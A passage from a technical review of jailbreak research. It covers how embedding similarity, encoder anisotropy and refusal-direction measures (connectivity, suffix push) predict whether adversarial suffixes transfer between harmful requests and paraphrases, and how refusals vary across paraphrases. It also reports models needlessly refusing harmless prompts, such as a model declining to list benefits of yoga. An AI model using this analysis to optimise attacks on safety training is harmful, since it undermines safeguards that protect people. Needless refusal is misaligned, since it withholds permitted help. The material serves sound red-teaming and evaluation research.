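But this holds exactly only if the individual parts are equally long. Suppose one text's individual part has length 2 and a similarity of 0.5 to our prompt's individual part, while another text's individual part has length 0.5 and is unrelated to the prompt's. The related text then has a measured similarity of 10/(√10 × √13) = 0.88 with the prompt, and the unrelated one 9/(√10 × √9.25) = 0.94. A text with a short individual part tends to have a high measured similarity to all other texts, whether or not they are related.

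### Measurements on current encoders

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured 19 encoders on seven sets of English sentence pairs. Ten are sentence encoders trained contrastively, and the rest are plain language models, whose internal activations can also serve as embeddings. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the share of total variance that falls on the most variable dimension (one entry of the vector).

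| Encoder | Contrastive training | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share of top dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | yes | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | yes | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| BGE-large | yes | 0.31 | 0.2% |
| E5-large | yes | 0.70 | 0.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 0.41 | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 0.57 | 15.0% |
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | 41.1% |

A similarity threshold is meaningful only for a specified encoder. A similarity of 0.7 is strong evidence that two texts are related if it comes from all-mpnet-base, but no evidence if it comes from E5-large. Cao likewise found that the E5 encoders gave similarities between 0.6 and 1 to pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2.

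An encoder with a high mean can still work well. E5-large has a higher mean than Qwen2.5-7B, but no dimension dominates its embeddings, so it resembles the simple model above, in which the ranking is preserved. Parupudi compared cosine with other simple similarity measures, such as one that uses only the rank order of the entries. On the ten encoders without a dominant dimension, including E5-large, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with human labels by an average of only 0.001. On the nine where the top dimension held more than 1% of the variance, the gain was 0.055, and cosine's own rank correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.60 on the other ten.

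The gap between related and unrelated pairs is a more useful measure than the mean alone. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of encoders for ancient languages, calculates this margin by subtracting the mean similarity of random pairs from that of true matches, then dividing by the standard deviation of the random pairs' similarities. A shared part like m leaves the margin unchanged. Across eight encoders, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.90 with success at finding the right match, compared with −0.62 for anisotropy. Eight encoders are too few to rely on the exact figures, as the study notes.

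### Dominant dimensions

When a few dimensions vary much more than the others, the ranking can change too. Suppose that embeddings have three entries, where the first depends only on punctuation and the other two on meaning. Four prompts combine two styles of punctuation with two meanings:

- A is (3, 1, 0).
- B is (3, 0, 1), with A's punctuation and a different meaning.
- C is (0, 1, 0), with A's meaning and different punctuation.
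- D is (0, 0, 1), which differs from A in both.

The cosine similarity of A and B is 9/10 = 0.90, while that of A and C is 1/√10, or about 0.32. B, the prompt with the same punctuation as A, ranks far above C, the prompt with the same meaning, so any similarity threshold low enough to include C also includes B.

Real language models have dimensions of this kind. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to the cosine similarity of random words. In two layers of XLNet, which has 768 dimensions, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. They then recalculated the similarities without the largest contributors. Removing one dimension from XLNet's last layer left similarities that explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones. Removing three from GPT-2's last layer left similarities that explained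 23%. After the removals, the pairs that looked similar were mostly different ones.

These dimensions often responded to full stops or to the first position in the text. Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual dimensions to zero to see how much the models' predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect. This matters for research on transfer because one of Ball and colleagues' two similarity measures comes from the attacked model's own activations. Raw cosine similarity between such activations can mostly reflect dimensions that barely affect the model's output.

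### Disputes over the cause and over cosine itself

Ethayarajh suggested that high anisotropy is inherent to, or at least a by-product of, how language models put words in context. Others have attributed it to rare words. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) argues against that explanation, because transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, also show anisotropy when they process characters, images or audio. In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) counter that the large models in the Pythia family are isotropic, meaning that their embeddings spread evenly around the origin. One such family is enough to refute a claim about all transformers, but training may still usually produce anisotropy.

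Later results also point to large differences between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that, among six recent large language models, GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times as much anisotropy as the next highest. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that a related property, roughly the number of directions a model's vectors use, depends strongly on training settings such as batch size, and that changing those settings doesn't reliably improve performance.

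The dispute matters little in practice for sentence encoders, because contrastive training can bring the mean similarity of random pairs close to 0 whatever the original language model was like, as it did for all-mpnet-base.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) object more basically that cosine similarity is arbitrary for some models. Their argument concerns linear models that make predictions from the inner product of two vectors, such as a user's and a film's. If you double the first entry of every film's vector and halve the first entry of every user's, the predictions stay the same, but the similarities between films change. Two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of 0. After the doubling, they are at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and have a similarity of 0.6. Because the predictions are identical, the data can't show which similarity is right. The argument doesn't carry over directly to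 encoders whose training loss uses cosine similarity, because stretching one dimension would change the loss. It's a bigger concern for the activations of ordinary language models, which aren't trained to be compared by angle.

### What the corrections repair

There are several standard corrections:

- **Centering** subtracts the average embedding from every embedding.
- **Standardization** also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary equally.
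- **Whitening** goes further and makes the dimensions uncorrelated as well.
- **Removing top components** means centering and then deleting the few directions with the most variance.

In the model with a shared part m, centering is all one needs, because the average embedding is m, and subtracting it leaves the true similarities of 0 and 0.8. The four prompts with a dominant dimension are harder to correct:

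| Correction | Similarity of A and B (same punctuation) | Similarity of A and C (same meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Centering | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| Standardization | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Whitening | 0 | 0 |
| Removing the top component | −1 | 1 |

Centering fails here because the first entry still varies much more than the others. Standardization ranks the pairs correctly because all three entries now count equally and two of them concern meaning. Whitening merges those two entries because they carry the same information, so punctuation and meaning get equal weight and the two pairs tie. Removing the top component works perfectly, but only because that component happens to be irrelevant.

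Results on real models are similar. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centering didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, while standardization brought similarities closer to human judgments in nearly every layer of every model. Centering can even hide anisotropy. As *IsoScore* (2021) points out, it brings the mean cosine of random pairs, the usual measure of anisotropy, close to 0 however unevenly the embeddings are spread.

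Removing top components goes back to Mu and Viswanath (2018), who found that word embeddings share a mean vector and a few dominant directions. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, these directions reflect a word's frequency rather than its meaning. Parupudi removed the top ten directions from all 19 encoders. On the nine with a dominant dimension, cosine's rank correlation with the human labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions had little effect. On the other ten encoders, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse because their top directions carried information about meaning.

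Contrastive training changes the encoder itself, so it can reduce both the shared part and the dominant dimensions, but it doesn't always do so. E5-large still had a mean similarity of 0.70, and E5-Mistral-7B still had a mildly dominant dimension. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) suggests that recent encoders differ in how evenly their embeddings are spread because more even embeddings work better for some tasks and less even ones for others.

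Centering and the other statistical corrections depend on the texts used to calculate them, which complicates their use in red teaming. If every prompt in the set uses the same fictional framing, the framing becomes part of the average embedding, and centering removes much of it, leaving mostly the topic of each request. This could discard the information most relevant to grouping prompts by the weakness they exploit. Calculating the average from a broad sample of ordinary text would avoid this, but would leave in whatever all attack prompts have in common.

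Even a perfect correction for anisotropy can't add information about the target model to the embeddings. If prompts p and q both work on one model but only p works on another, their similarity is still the same for both models. Centering or whitening changes it equally for both. An encoder could be trained on records of which prompts succeeded against a particular target, but the information about the target would then come from those attacks, and collecting it would require the queries that embedding distance was supposed to make unnecessary.

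Similarity could still predict transfer to some extent. Encoders and target models learn from similar kinds of text, so a target may treat two prompts alike for some of the same reasons an encoder places them close together, but how often this happens has to be tested. Measuring similarity in the target's own activations at least uses information about the target. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), the changes that attacks made to a model's activations clustered by attack type. Even adversarial suffixes formed a group, although they had no readable meaning and differed between requests. But the paper cautions that attacks in the same cluster don't necessarily work in the same way.

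## Transfer of an attack from one request to another

If semantic similarity predicts transfer, an adversarial suffix that gets a model to answer one harmful question should be more likely to work on a similar question than on a dissimilar one. Ball and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They first posted their study in October 2025 and later revised it substantially. The results below come from the revised version, *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2026), except where the first version is mentioned.

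### The experiment

The requests are the 100 harmful questions of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten categories of misuse. For each request, the researchers ran the search method of Zou and colleagues 100 times with different random seeds, which gave them 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, a total of 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

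They did this for Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Suffixes often transfer on Qwen and Vicuna but rarely on the two Llama models. In one experiment in the first version, ordinary suffixes succeeded against Llama 3.2 only 1.4% of the time on 20 requests that it refused without a suffix.

The judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A research assistant reviewed 2,000 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.65% of them. The judges that Wan and colleagues compared agreed with each other much less. But 28% of the reviewed responses were successes, a far higher share than the Llama models usually produce, and errors matter more when successes are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed and the judge also marks 1% of the failures as successes, about half of the recorded successes are false. Random errors would weaken every predictor, so they can't explain why one predictor does much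 better than another.

### Why requests and suffixes need their own terms

Ball and colleagues analyzed the outcomes with a mixed-effects logistic regression. For a suffix s that they made for request p and tried on request q, it has the form

log-odds of success = b₀ + β × similarity(p, q) + u(q) + v(p) + w(s)

Here b₀ is a constant, u(q) is how easy the target request is, v(p) is how strong the suffixes made for p are in general, and w(s) is how strong this particular suffix is compared with the others made for p. The last three are random effects, meaning that the regression treats each as a draw from a bell curve centered on zero and estimates the curve's width.

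Without u(q), easy requests could make similarity look useful when it isn't. Suppose half the requests are mild and lie close together in embedding space, while the other half are severe and scattered. Every suffix works on 60% of the mild requests and 10% of the severe ones, whichever request it was made for. The most similar pairs consist of two mild requests, and transfer succeeds for 60% of them. For the other pairs, the average is 27% (10% from mild to severe, 60% from severe to mild, and 10% from severe to severe). Similarity therefore predicts transfer across all pairs, but it adds nothing once we know which request the suffix is attached to.

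Requests that a model answers without any attack also complicate the request term. Vicuna fails to refuse some of the 100 questions even with no suffix. Since 990,000 is the full number of combinations, the regressions apparently include these requests, and almost any suffix will seem to transfer to them.

Suffixes vary at least as much as requests in how often attacks succeed. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, while the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A regression without the suffix term w(s) would treat each success of a strong suffix as independent evidence about similarity.

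Treating these terms as random rather than estimating each one separately helps with suffixes that never work. A separate estimate for such a suffix would be minus infinity, because no finite log-odds gives a probability of zero. A random effect pulls the estimate toward the average across suffixes, which is reasonable when there are only 99 attempts.

The regression still leaves out one source of dependence, because it has no term for the pair of requests. Similarity is the same in both directions, so 100 requests have only 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 similarity values, and each appears in 200 rows. If suffixes made for request p happen to work on request q for some reason unrelated to similarity, the regression will count up to 100 successes as separate evidence. The published significance levels for similarity are therefore probably too optimistic, and it's better to look at the size of the coefficients.

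### How well similarity predicts transfer

Across the four models and both similarity measures (the target model's activations and the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2), the coefficients range from 0.041 to 0.651 per standard deviation. All are positive, so suffixes transfer somewhat better between similar requests. The table converts the smallest and largest coefficients into probabilities for a suffix that would have a 10% chance of success on a request of average similarity.

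| | Smallest coefficient | Largest coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds per standard deviation | 0.041 | 0.651 |
| Odds ratio | 1.04 | 1.92 |
| Chance of success, one standard deviation more similar | 10.4% | 17.6% |
| Chance of success, two standard deviations more similar | 10.8% | 29.0% |

Similarity has no practical use at the lower end of its range. High similarity is informative, but it doesn't justify treating two requests as one finding. At two standard deviations above the average similarity, the suffix would still fail 71% of the time, and only about 2% of pairs are more similar than that if similarities follow a bell curve.

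Similarity alone explains between 0% and 4.8% of the variance in transfer. These percentages slightly understate the effect because of how R² works in a logistic regression. The usual calculation measures variance on the log-odds scale and adds a fixed π²/3, or about 3.29, for the randomness of any yes-or-no outcome. A coefficient of 0.651 contributes a variance of 0.651² = 0.42. Even if all requests were equally easy and all suffixes equally strong, its share would be 0.42 / (0.42 + 3.29), or 11%. Differences between requests and between suffixes lower it further.

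Similarity in the target model's activations predicted transfer better than similarity from the sentence encoder, which makes sense because the encoder has no information about the target. But this result depends on the analysis. The first version used simpler regressions without random effects, and it had only one suffix per request for Vicuna and Llama 2. In that version, the sentence encoder had the larger coefficient for Qwen (0.25 against 0.10) and Vicuna (0.42 against 0.34), and the coefficient for activation similarity was negative for Llama 2 (−0.15, against 0.18 for the encoder). The revised analysis is more trustworthy because it accounts for some suffixes being stronger and some requests being easier to attack. In both versions, the effect of similarity is small.

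A cruder check is to compare transfer within and between categories of harm. In *AnchorRep*, a paper about a defense, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that suffixes moved to a different request succeeded 51% of the time on Mistral-7B. The suffixes often did better on requests from other categories than on those from their own, although this varied a lot between models. If a shared topic helped much, we'd expect the reverse.

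Some attack methods group requests by embedding, but their success isn't evidence that similarity predicts transfer. In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) cluster requests with a sentence encoder but use the target model's output probabilities to choose which earlier attack to reuse, so their results don't isolate the effect of similarity.

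### The refusal direction

Ball and colleagues found much better predictors in the target model's internal representation of a request. Their measures build on the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector of activations, and each layer of the network adds something to that vector. Arditi and colleagues ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

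r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Each layer and token position after the instruction, where the chat format marks the end of the user's message, gives a different r. They tested every candidate on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They then chose the one that best prevented refusals when removed from the activations and best caused refusals when added, while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible.

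They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. These are interventions, so they show that the direction affects refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

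But the direction is only part of the mechanism. In one test, Llama-2-7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but to only 22.6% when it had its default one.

Later research also casts doubt on the title's claim of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions differ, but they are more similar for related kinds of refusal. Pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect, increasing both refusals of harmful requests and needless refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction for Gemma-2-9B into parts that correspond to different categories.

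According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated refusal from the model's recognition that a request is harmful. Recognition appears at the instruction itself, and refusal at the tokens just after it. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Ball and colleagues take their activations around the boundary between the instruction and the tokens that follow, so their measures may combine recognition and refusal.

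### Three measures of requests and suffixes

Let a be the model's activation for a request on its own, and a′ its activation for the same request with a suffix added. Both come from the layer that gave the best refusal direction, r.

**Refusal connectivity** is how far the request alone lies along the refusal direction:

connectivity = a · r

**Suffix push** is how much the suffix reduces this:

push = a · r − a′ · r

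**Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions. Writing proj(x) = ((x · r) / ‖r‖²) r for the part of x that lies along r,

orthogonal shift = ‖(a′ − proj(a′)) − (a − proj(a))‖

Suppose, for example, that each vector has two entries and the average activation is (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, so r = (2, 0). A request has the activation a = (4, 1), so its connectivity is 4×2 + 1×0 = 8. One suffix changes the activation to (1, 3). The dot product with r is now 2, so the push is 8 − 2 = 6. The part perpendicular to r changes from (0, 1) to (0, 3), so the orthogonal shift is 2. Another suffix changes the original activation to (3, 6), which gives a push of 8 − 6 = 2 and an orthogonal shift of 5.

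If the refusal direction works as Arditi and colleagues describe, the first suffix should be more likely to succeed. The second changes the model's activations more overall, but mostly in ways that don't necessarily affect refusal.

Connectivity is a property of the request alone. Push and orthogonal shift depend on both the request and the suffix, since the same suffix can move two requests by different amounts.

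### How much these measures explain

Ball and colleagues fitted a joint regression with all three measures, their pairwise products, and the same random effects as before. They then added the similarity of the requests, calculated from the target model's activations. The first three rows of the table are from the regression without similarity. Each coefficient is for an increase of one standard deviation, with the other measures at their averages.

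| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained without similarity | 68.8% | 49.5% | 59.2% | 19.4% |
| Variance explained with similarity | 69.3% | 49.3% | 60.8% | 20.5% |
| Coefficient of similarity when added | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

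Suffix push has the largest coefficient for every model except Vicuna, where connectivity has a negative coefficient that is larger in magnitude. One extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by 2.9 for Llama 3.2, 21 for Qwen, 32 for Vicuna and 37 for Llama 2. For Qwen, that raises a 10% chance of success to 70%.

Adding similarity to the regression barely changes the variance explained. The biggest gain is 1.6 percentage points, for Llama 2, and for Vicuna the figure falls slightly. But for Llama 2, similarity still carries information that push and connectivity don't, with a coefficient of 0.62 (an odds ratio of 1.86) when the other measures are included. Its effect there also depends on the suffix. The product of push and similarity has a coefficient of −0.34, so for a suffix with one standard deviation more push than average, the coefficient of similarity drops to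 0.28. Similarity therefore seems to matter most for suffixes with weak push. The other models show no sizable pattern of this kind.

Comparing similarity's 4.8% at best with the 69% for Qwen puts similarity at a disadvantage. All 100 suffixes made for a request have the same similarity score for any given target, so similarity can't explain why one of them works and another doesn't. Push is calculated separately for each suffix, so it can explain these differences, and because suffixes vary so much in strength, it has far more variance available to explain. Similarity's coefficient is a fairer test of the assumption, and it is positive but mostly small.

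The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret because its coefficient is positive for Qwen and Llama 3.2 but negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. In the first version, it was positive for all four models, and for Llama 2 it was 1.20, nearly as large as the coefficient of push. Suffixes with a larger average orthogonal shift still tend to transfer to more requests. Perhaps strong suffixes move activations further in every direction, so the orthogonal shift partly reflects a suffix's strength. Once the regression accounts for push and the strength of each suffix, the remaining effect of the orthogonal shift has no consistent sign across models.

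The findings on multiple refusal directions suggest another reason. If a model has several refusal directions, a movement perpendicular to r could weaken refusal, strengthen it or not affect it. The orthogonal shift measures only the length of the movement, so it doesn't distinguish between these effects.

Ball and colleagues also applied the three measures to transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. For suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen, the results resembled those within Qwen, with coefficients of −1.26 for connectivity, 1.34 for push and 0.53 for orthogonal shift. For suffixes made on Qwen and tried on Llama 3.2, none of the measures had a significant effect.

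This null result is weak evidence about the measures, because hardly any suffix from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. The regression's constant is −23.25, which would make the chance of success for an average combination less than one in ten billion. The three measures explain 4.0% of the variance, and together with the random effects they explain 98.3%. With so few successes, the regression can explain nearly all of them by treating a few requests or suffixes as exceptional, which leaves almost nothing to estimate the other effects from.

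### Explaining transfer and forecasting it

Calculating a suffix's push on a new request requires running the target model on that request with the suffix attached. Letting the model answer and checking whether the attack succeeds would then take only a little more work. Push is therefore more useful for explaining why a suffix transfers than for predicting whether it will transfer to an untested request.

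Connectivity and push together also give away where the activation ends up. By definition,

a′ · r = connectivity − push

which is how strongly the model still represents refusal after reading the suffix. If only this remaining amount mattered, connectivity would have a negative coefficient and push a positive one, as they do for all four models (although connectivity isn't significant for Llama 3.2). The regression is then close to saying that a model complies when its activations no longer point toward refusal. That's informative about the mechanism, and it didn't have to be true, but it's measured just before the model starts its answer. Similarity has the harder task of predicting the outcome from two requests before anyone has tried the suffix on the second.

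Connectivity is the only one of the three measures available before a suffix exists. For Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2, it helps identify requests that are harder to attack, and the results of a small experiment in rewording requests are consistent with this. But connectivity gives no reason to expect a suffix made for one request to work on another.

A property of the suffix could be more useful for forecasting. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how strongly a suffix dominates the activations from which the model begins its answer, averaged over ten requests. Across 350 suffixes, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62) with the share of a larger set of requests on which the suffix worked. Averaging over 20 other requests gave similar values. The relationship also appeared when they measured dominance on a single randomly chosen request, and when they used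 only attempts that the model had refused. Measuring a suffix's dominance on some requests can therefore help predict how widely it will transfer to others. This requires access to the model's internals, but not generating any answers.

This kind of forecast ranks suffixes by general strength and ignores how similar the requests are. The random effect w(s) removes that general strength from the test of similarity. Someone who wants to know whether a suffix will work on a new request may learn more from its results on a few arbitrary requests than from its result on the most similar one. Ball and colleagues did not test this directly, but the wide variation between suffixes and the small coefficients for similarity both suggest it.

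None of these correlations shows that push causes transfer. In a partial test in the first version, the researchers changed the suffix search to favor suffixes with more push. The success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell to about 1% at the two strongest. This is some evidence of a causal effect because each setting had 40,000 suffix-request pairs, but those pairs came from only 2,000 suffixes and 20 requests.

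The same test gives much weaker evidence for the orthogonal shift. Successes rose from 29 to 53 out of 2,000 at the best setting, but those 2,000 combinations used just 100 suffixes, so a couple of unusually strong suffixes could produce that difference. Picking the best of six settings afterward also makes both results look somewhat better than they are.

### Could anisotropy hide a stronger effect?

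Anisotropy might seem to explain why similarity predicts transfer so poorly. If even unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.9, related ones can't score much higher.

But Ball and colleagues standardized similarity before fitting the regression, by subtracting the average over all pairs and dividing by the standard deviation:

z = (similarity − average) / standard deviation

A uniform shift or rescaling of the similarities can't explain the weak effect, because standardization removes both. Suppose three pairs of requests have similarities of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and a component shared by all embeddings turns these into 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.94 and the standard deviation falls from 0.33 to 0.033, but both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 after standardization. The regression therefore gives the same coefficient for both.

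For the sentence encoder, as Parupudi's measurements showed, there is hardly any anisotropy to worry about in the first place.

Standardization doesn't help if anisotropy changes the order of the pairs. Dominant dimensions like those Timkey and van Schijndel found could change the order when similarity is computed from activations, and rescaling each dimension before taking the cosine might then improve the predictions. But activations already predicted transfer better than the encoder, which has no dominant dimension, so any such distortion isn't severe enough to remove their advantage.

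### Limits of the study

All 100 requests are harmful questions, so they probably resemble one another more than prompts in general do. This narrows the range of similarity, which affects the coefficient because it is measured per standard deviation. If the standard deviation of similarity is 0.1 among these requests and the coefficient is 0.2, the log-odds of transfer rise by 2 for each full unit of similarity. In a more varied set with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same relationship would give a coefficient of 0.5. Similarity would then look more important and explain more variance.

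A wider range might not be fairer, however. Adding harmless requests would widen it, but a model answers those without any attack, so they can't show whether an attack transfers. A larger and more varied collection of harmful requests would be a better test, as would attacks on agents, where the forbidden outcome might be a payment instead of an answer.

The suffixes are nonsense strings that don't refer to anything in the request, so there is no obvious reason why one should suit a particular topic. An attack in ordinary language might depend on the topic much more, in which case the similarity of the requests could also matter more. For example, a framing about a chemistry lesson would fit some requests and make others absurd. But a very general framing might work whatever the topic. Because this study used only one type of attack, its coefficients shouldn't be applied to role play, persuasion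 or conversations over several messages. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* found that different types of jailbreak shift activations in partly similar ways. This suggests that push may matter beyond suffixes, but it doesn't show how well the similarity of requests would predict transfer for other types of attack.

The four models are also small and old, with at most about 13 billion parameters each and release dates in 2023 or 2024. Their results vary too much to reliably predict the coefficients for a much larger model with different safety training. The three refusal measures explain 69% of the variance for Qwen but only 19% for Llama 3.2. In the joint regression, the coefficient for similarity is 0.62 for Llama 2 and slightly negative for Vicuna.

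The study's most serious limitation for red-teaming tools is probably that it contains few, if any, near-duplicates. JailbreakBench consists of 100 different questions, while a tool that removes duplicates acts on pairs with a similarity of perhaps 0.95. The relationship could be weak among different questions but strong among prompts that ask almost the same thing. Testing whether such prompts succeed and fail together requires keeping the request fixed and changing only its wording.

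## Transfer across paraphrases

A red-teaming tool may discard one of two prompts with nearly the same meaning, on the assumption that both would have the same outcome. Before testing this assumption, we need to know how often a single prompt has the same outcome twice, because language models' outputs are usually partly random.

### Disagreement by chance

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, with no attack applied, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label. Among responses at temperature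 1 only, 13% to 24% of requests did.

The judge caused some of this variation. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. Making partial compliance a separate category also added to the variation. When Larsen counted it as full compliance, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 25% to 18%, and when he counted it as refusal, the share fell to 11%.

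These models refused most of the requests, which limits how much their answers can vary. Each model's answers were less stable on the requests it complied with more often. Attacks that sometimes work should therefore produce more disagreement by chance than these bare requests did.

Suppose two paraphrases of an attack each succeed 30% of the time, independently. If we try each of them once, they disagree when one works and the other fails:

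0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

If two paraphrases each succeed 30% of the time and their outcomes are independent, they disagree in 42% of cases, even though they are equally effective. Paraphrases that differ in effectiveness may disagree only slightly more often. If one succeeds 30% of the time and the other 50%, they disagree in 50% of cases.

To separate a real difference from chance, we have to try each prompt at least twice. For prompts with success rates p and q, one trial of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two trials of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for one prompt and 2q(1 − q) for the other. Subtracting the average of those two from the disagreement between the prompts leaves

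(p − q)²

With rates of 30% and 50%, this is 0.50 − (0.42 + 0.50)/2 = 0.04, or (0.50 − 0.30)², and only this 0.04 reflects a difference between the paraphrases.

Counting an attack as successful if any of several tries works can instead hide differences between prompts. With ten tries each, a prompt with a 30% success rate succeeds at least once 97% of the time, and one with a 60% rate almost always does. The two will seem to behave alike even though one succeeds twice as often per try.

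### How much small variations matter

Chance enters at two points when someone tries many slightly different versions of a prompt. Some versions may really be more effective than others, and any one version may work on one try and fail on the next. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models both. The probability that one response to one variation is harmful is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

with a maximum of 1. Here α is the resistance that all variations of a prompt share, η is the extra resistance of one particular variation, and T is the temperature. The model draws η at random from an exponential distribution with mean 1/β, where β also depends on the prompt. Averaging over all variations gives the prompt its own success rate:

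average success rate = e^(−α) × βT / (1 + βT)

Biroli fitted this formula to 400 or slightly fewer harmful requests for each of several open models. The table shows the formula's results for a prompt with the central fitted values of α and β, at temperature 1.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate any variation can have | 6.9% | 11.8% |
| Average rate over all variations | 4.9% | 1.3% |
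| Rate of the median variation | 5.2% | 0.04% |

For Gemma, most variations have about the same chance of success, so when one works and another fails, it's mostly luck. For Qwen, most variations almost never work, and about 8% of them account for more than half of all successes. Near-identical inputs can then have very different success rates, and repeating each one many times would show it. (Biroli adjusted the size of the variations separately for each model, so the contrast may partly reflect that choice.)

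Biroli trained a linear probe, a simple predictor, on the model's activations just before it answered. On held-out data, the probe explained 69% of these differences between variations of the same prompt. Cosine similarity would be of little use here, since all the variations are close to the original.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% of responses as unsafe, while a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same responses. In a blind audit, a human agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's. The statistical model fitted both sets of labels about equally well, so its form seems more trustworthy than its success rates. Most of the variations were small numerical changes to the input rather than rewordings. A true paraphrase changes the input more and could easily change α too.

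### ParaGuard

The largest test of consistency across actual paraphrases is ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts presented in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025). ParaGuard measures how models wrongly refuse harmless prompts and contains no attacks, so it can't show directly whether an attack survives paraphrasing.

Anonto and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from three existing benchmarks and generated five paraphrases of each. A paraphrase had to meet three conditions:

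- Its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original's.
- Its overlap with the original in characters was at most 0.90, which excluded trivial edits.
- Its risk score, from three automatic classifiers, was between 0.30 and 0.70.

The last condition selects prompts near the boundary between what looks safe and what looks harmful. Models should be less consistent there than on ordinary prompts. The first condition is too loose to guarantee that the intent stayed the same, because sentence encoders often give a sentence and its negation a similarity much higher than 0.60. A score of 0.60 does show that two prompts are related, since the encoder used here, MiniLM-L6-v2, gives unrelated texts a similarity near 0.

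Each model answered at temperature 0, and a list of refusal phrases determined whether it had accepted or rejected the prompt. For every rejected prompt r, the researchers found the five accepted prompts with the closest embeddings. They compared r with each of these neighbors a:

confusion score(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Drift is the average cosine distance between matched tokens of the two prompts. Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. Perplexity contrast is the difference in how improbable each whole prompt is under the model, rescaled from 0 to 1. A pair with a drift of 0.8, a probability shift of 0.3 and a perplexity contrast of 0.7 has a score of 0.32 + 0.03 + 0.35 = 0.70.

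Each rejected prompt's score is the average over its five neighbors. The **Confusion Index** is the mean of these scores, the **Confusion Rate** is the share that are at least 0.75, and the **Confusion Depth** is their standard deviation.

| Model | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.749 | 50.13% | 0.028 | 62.2% |
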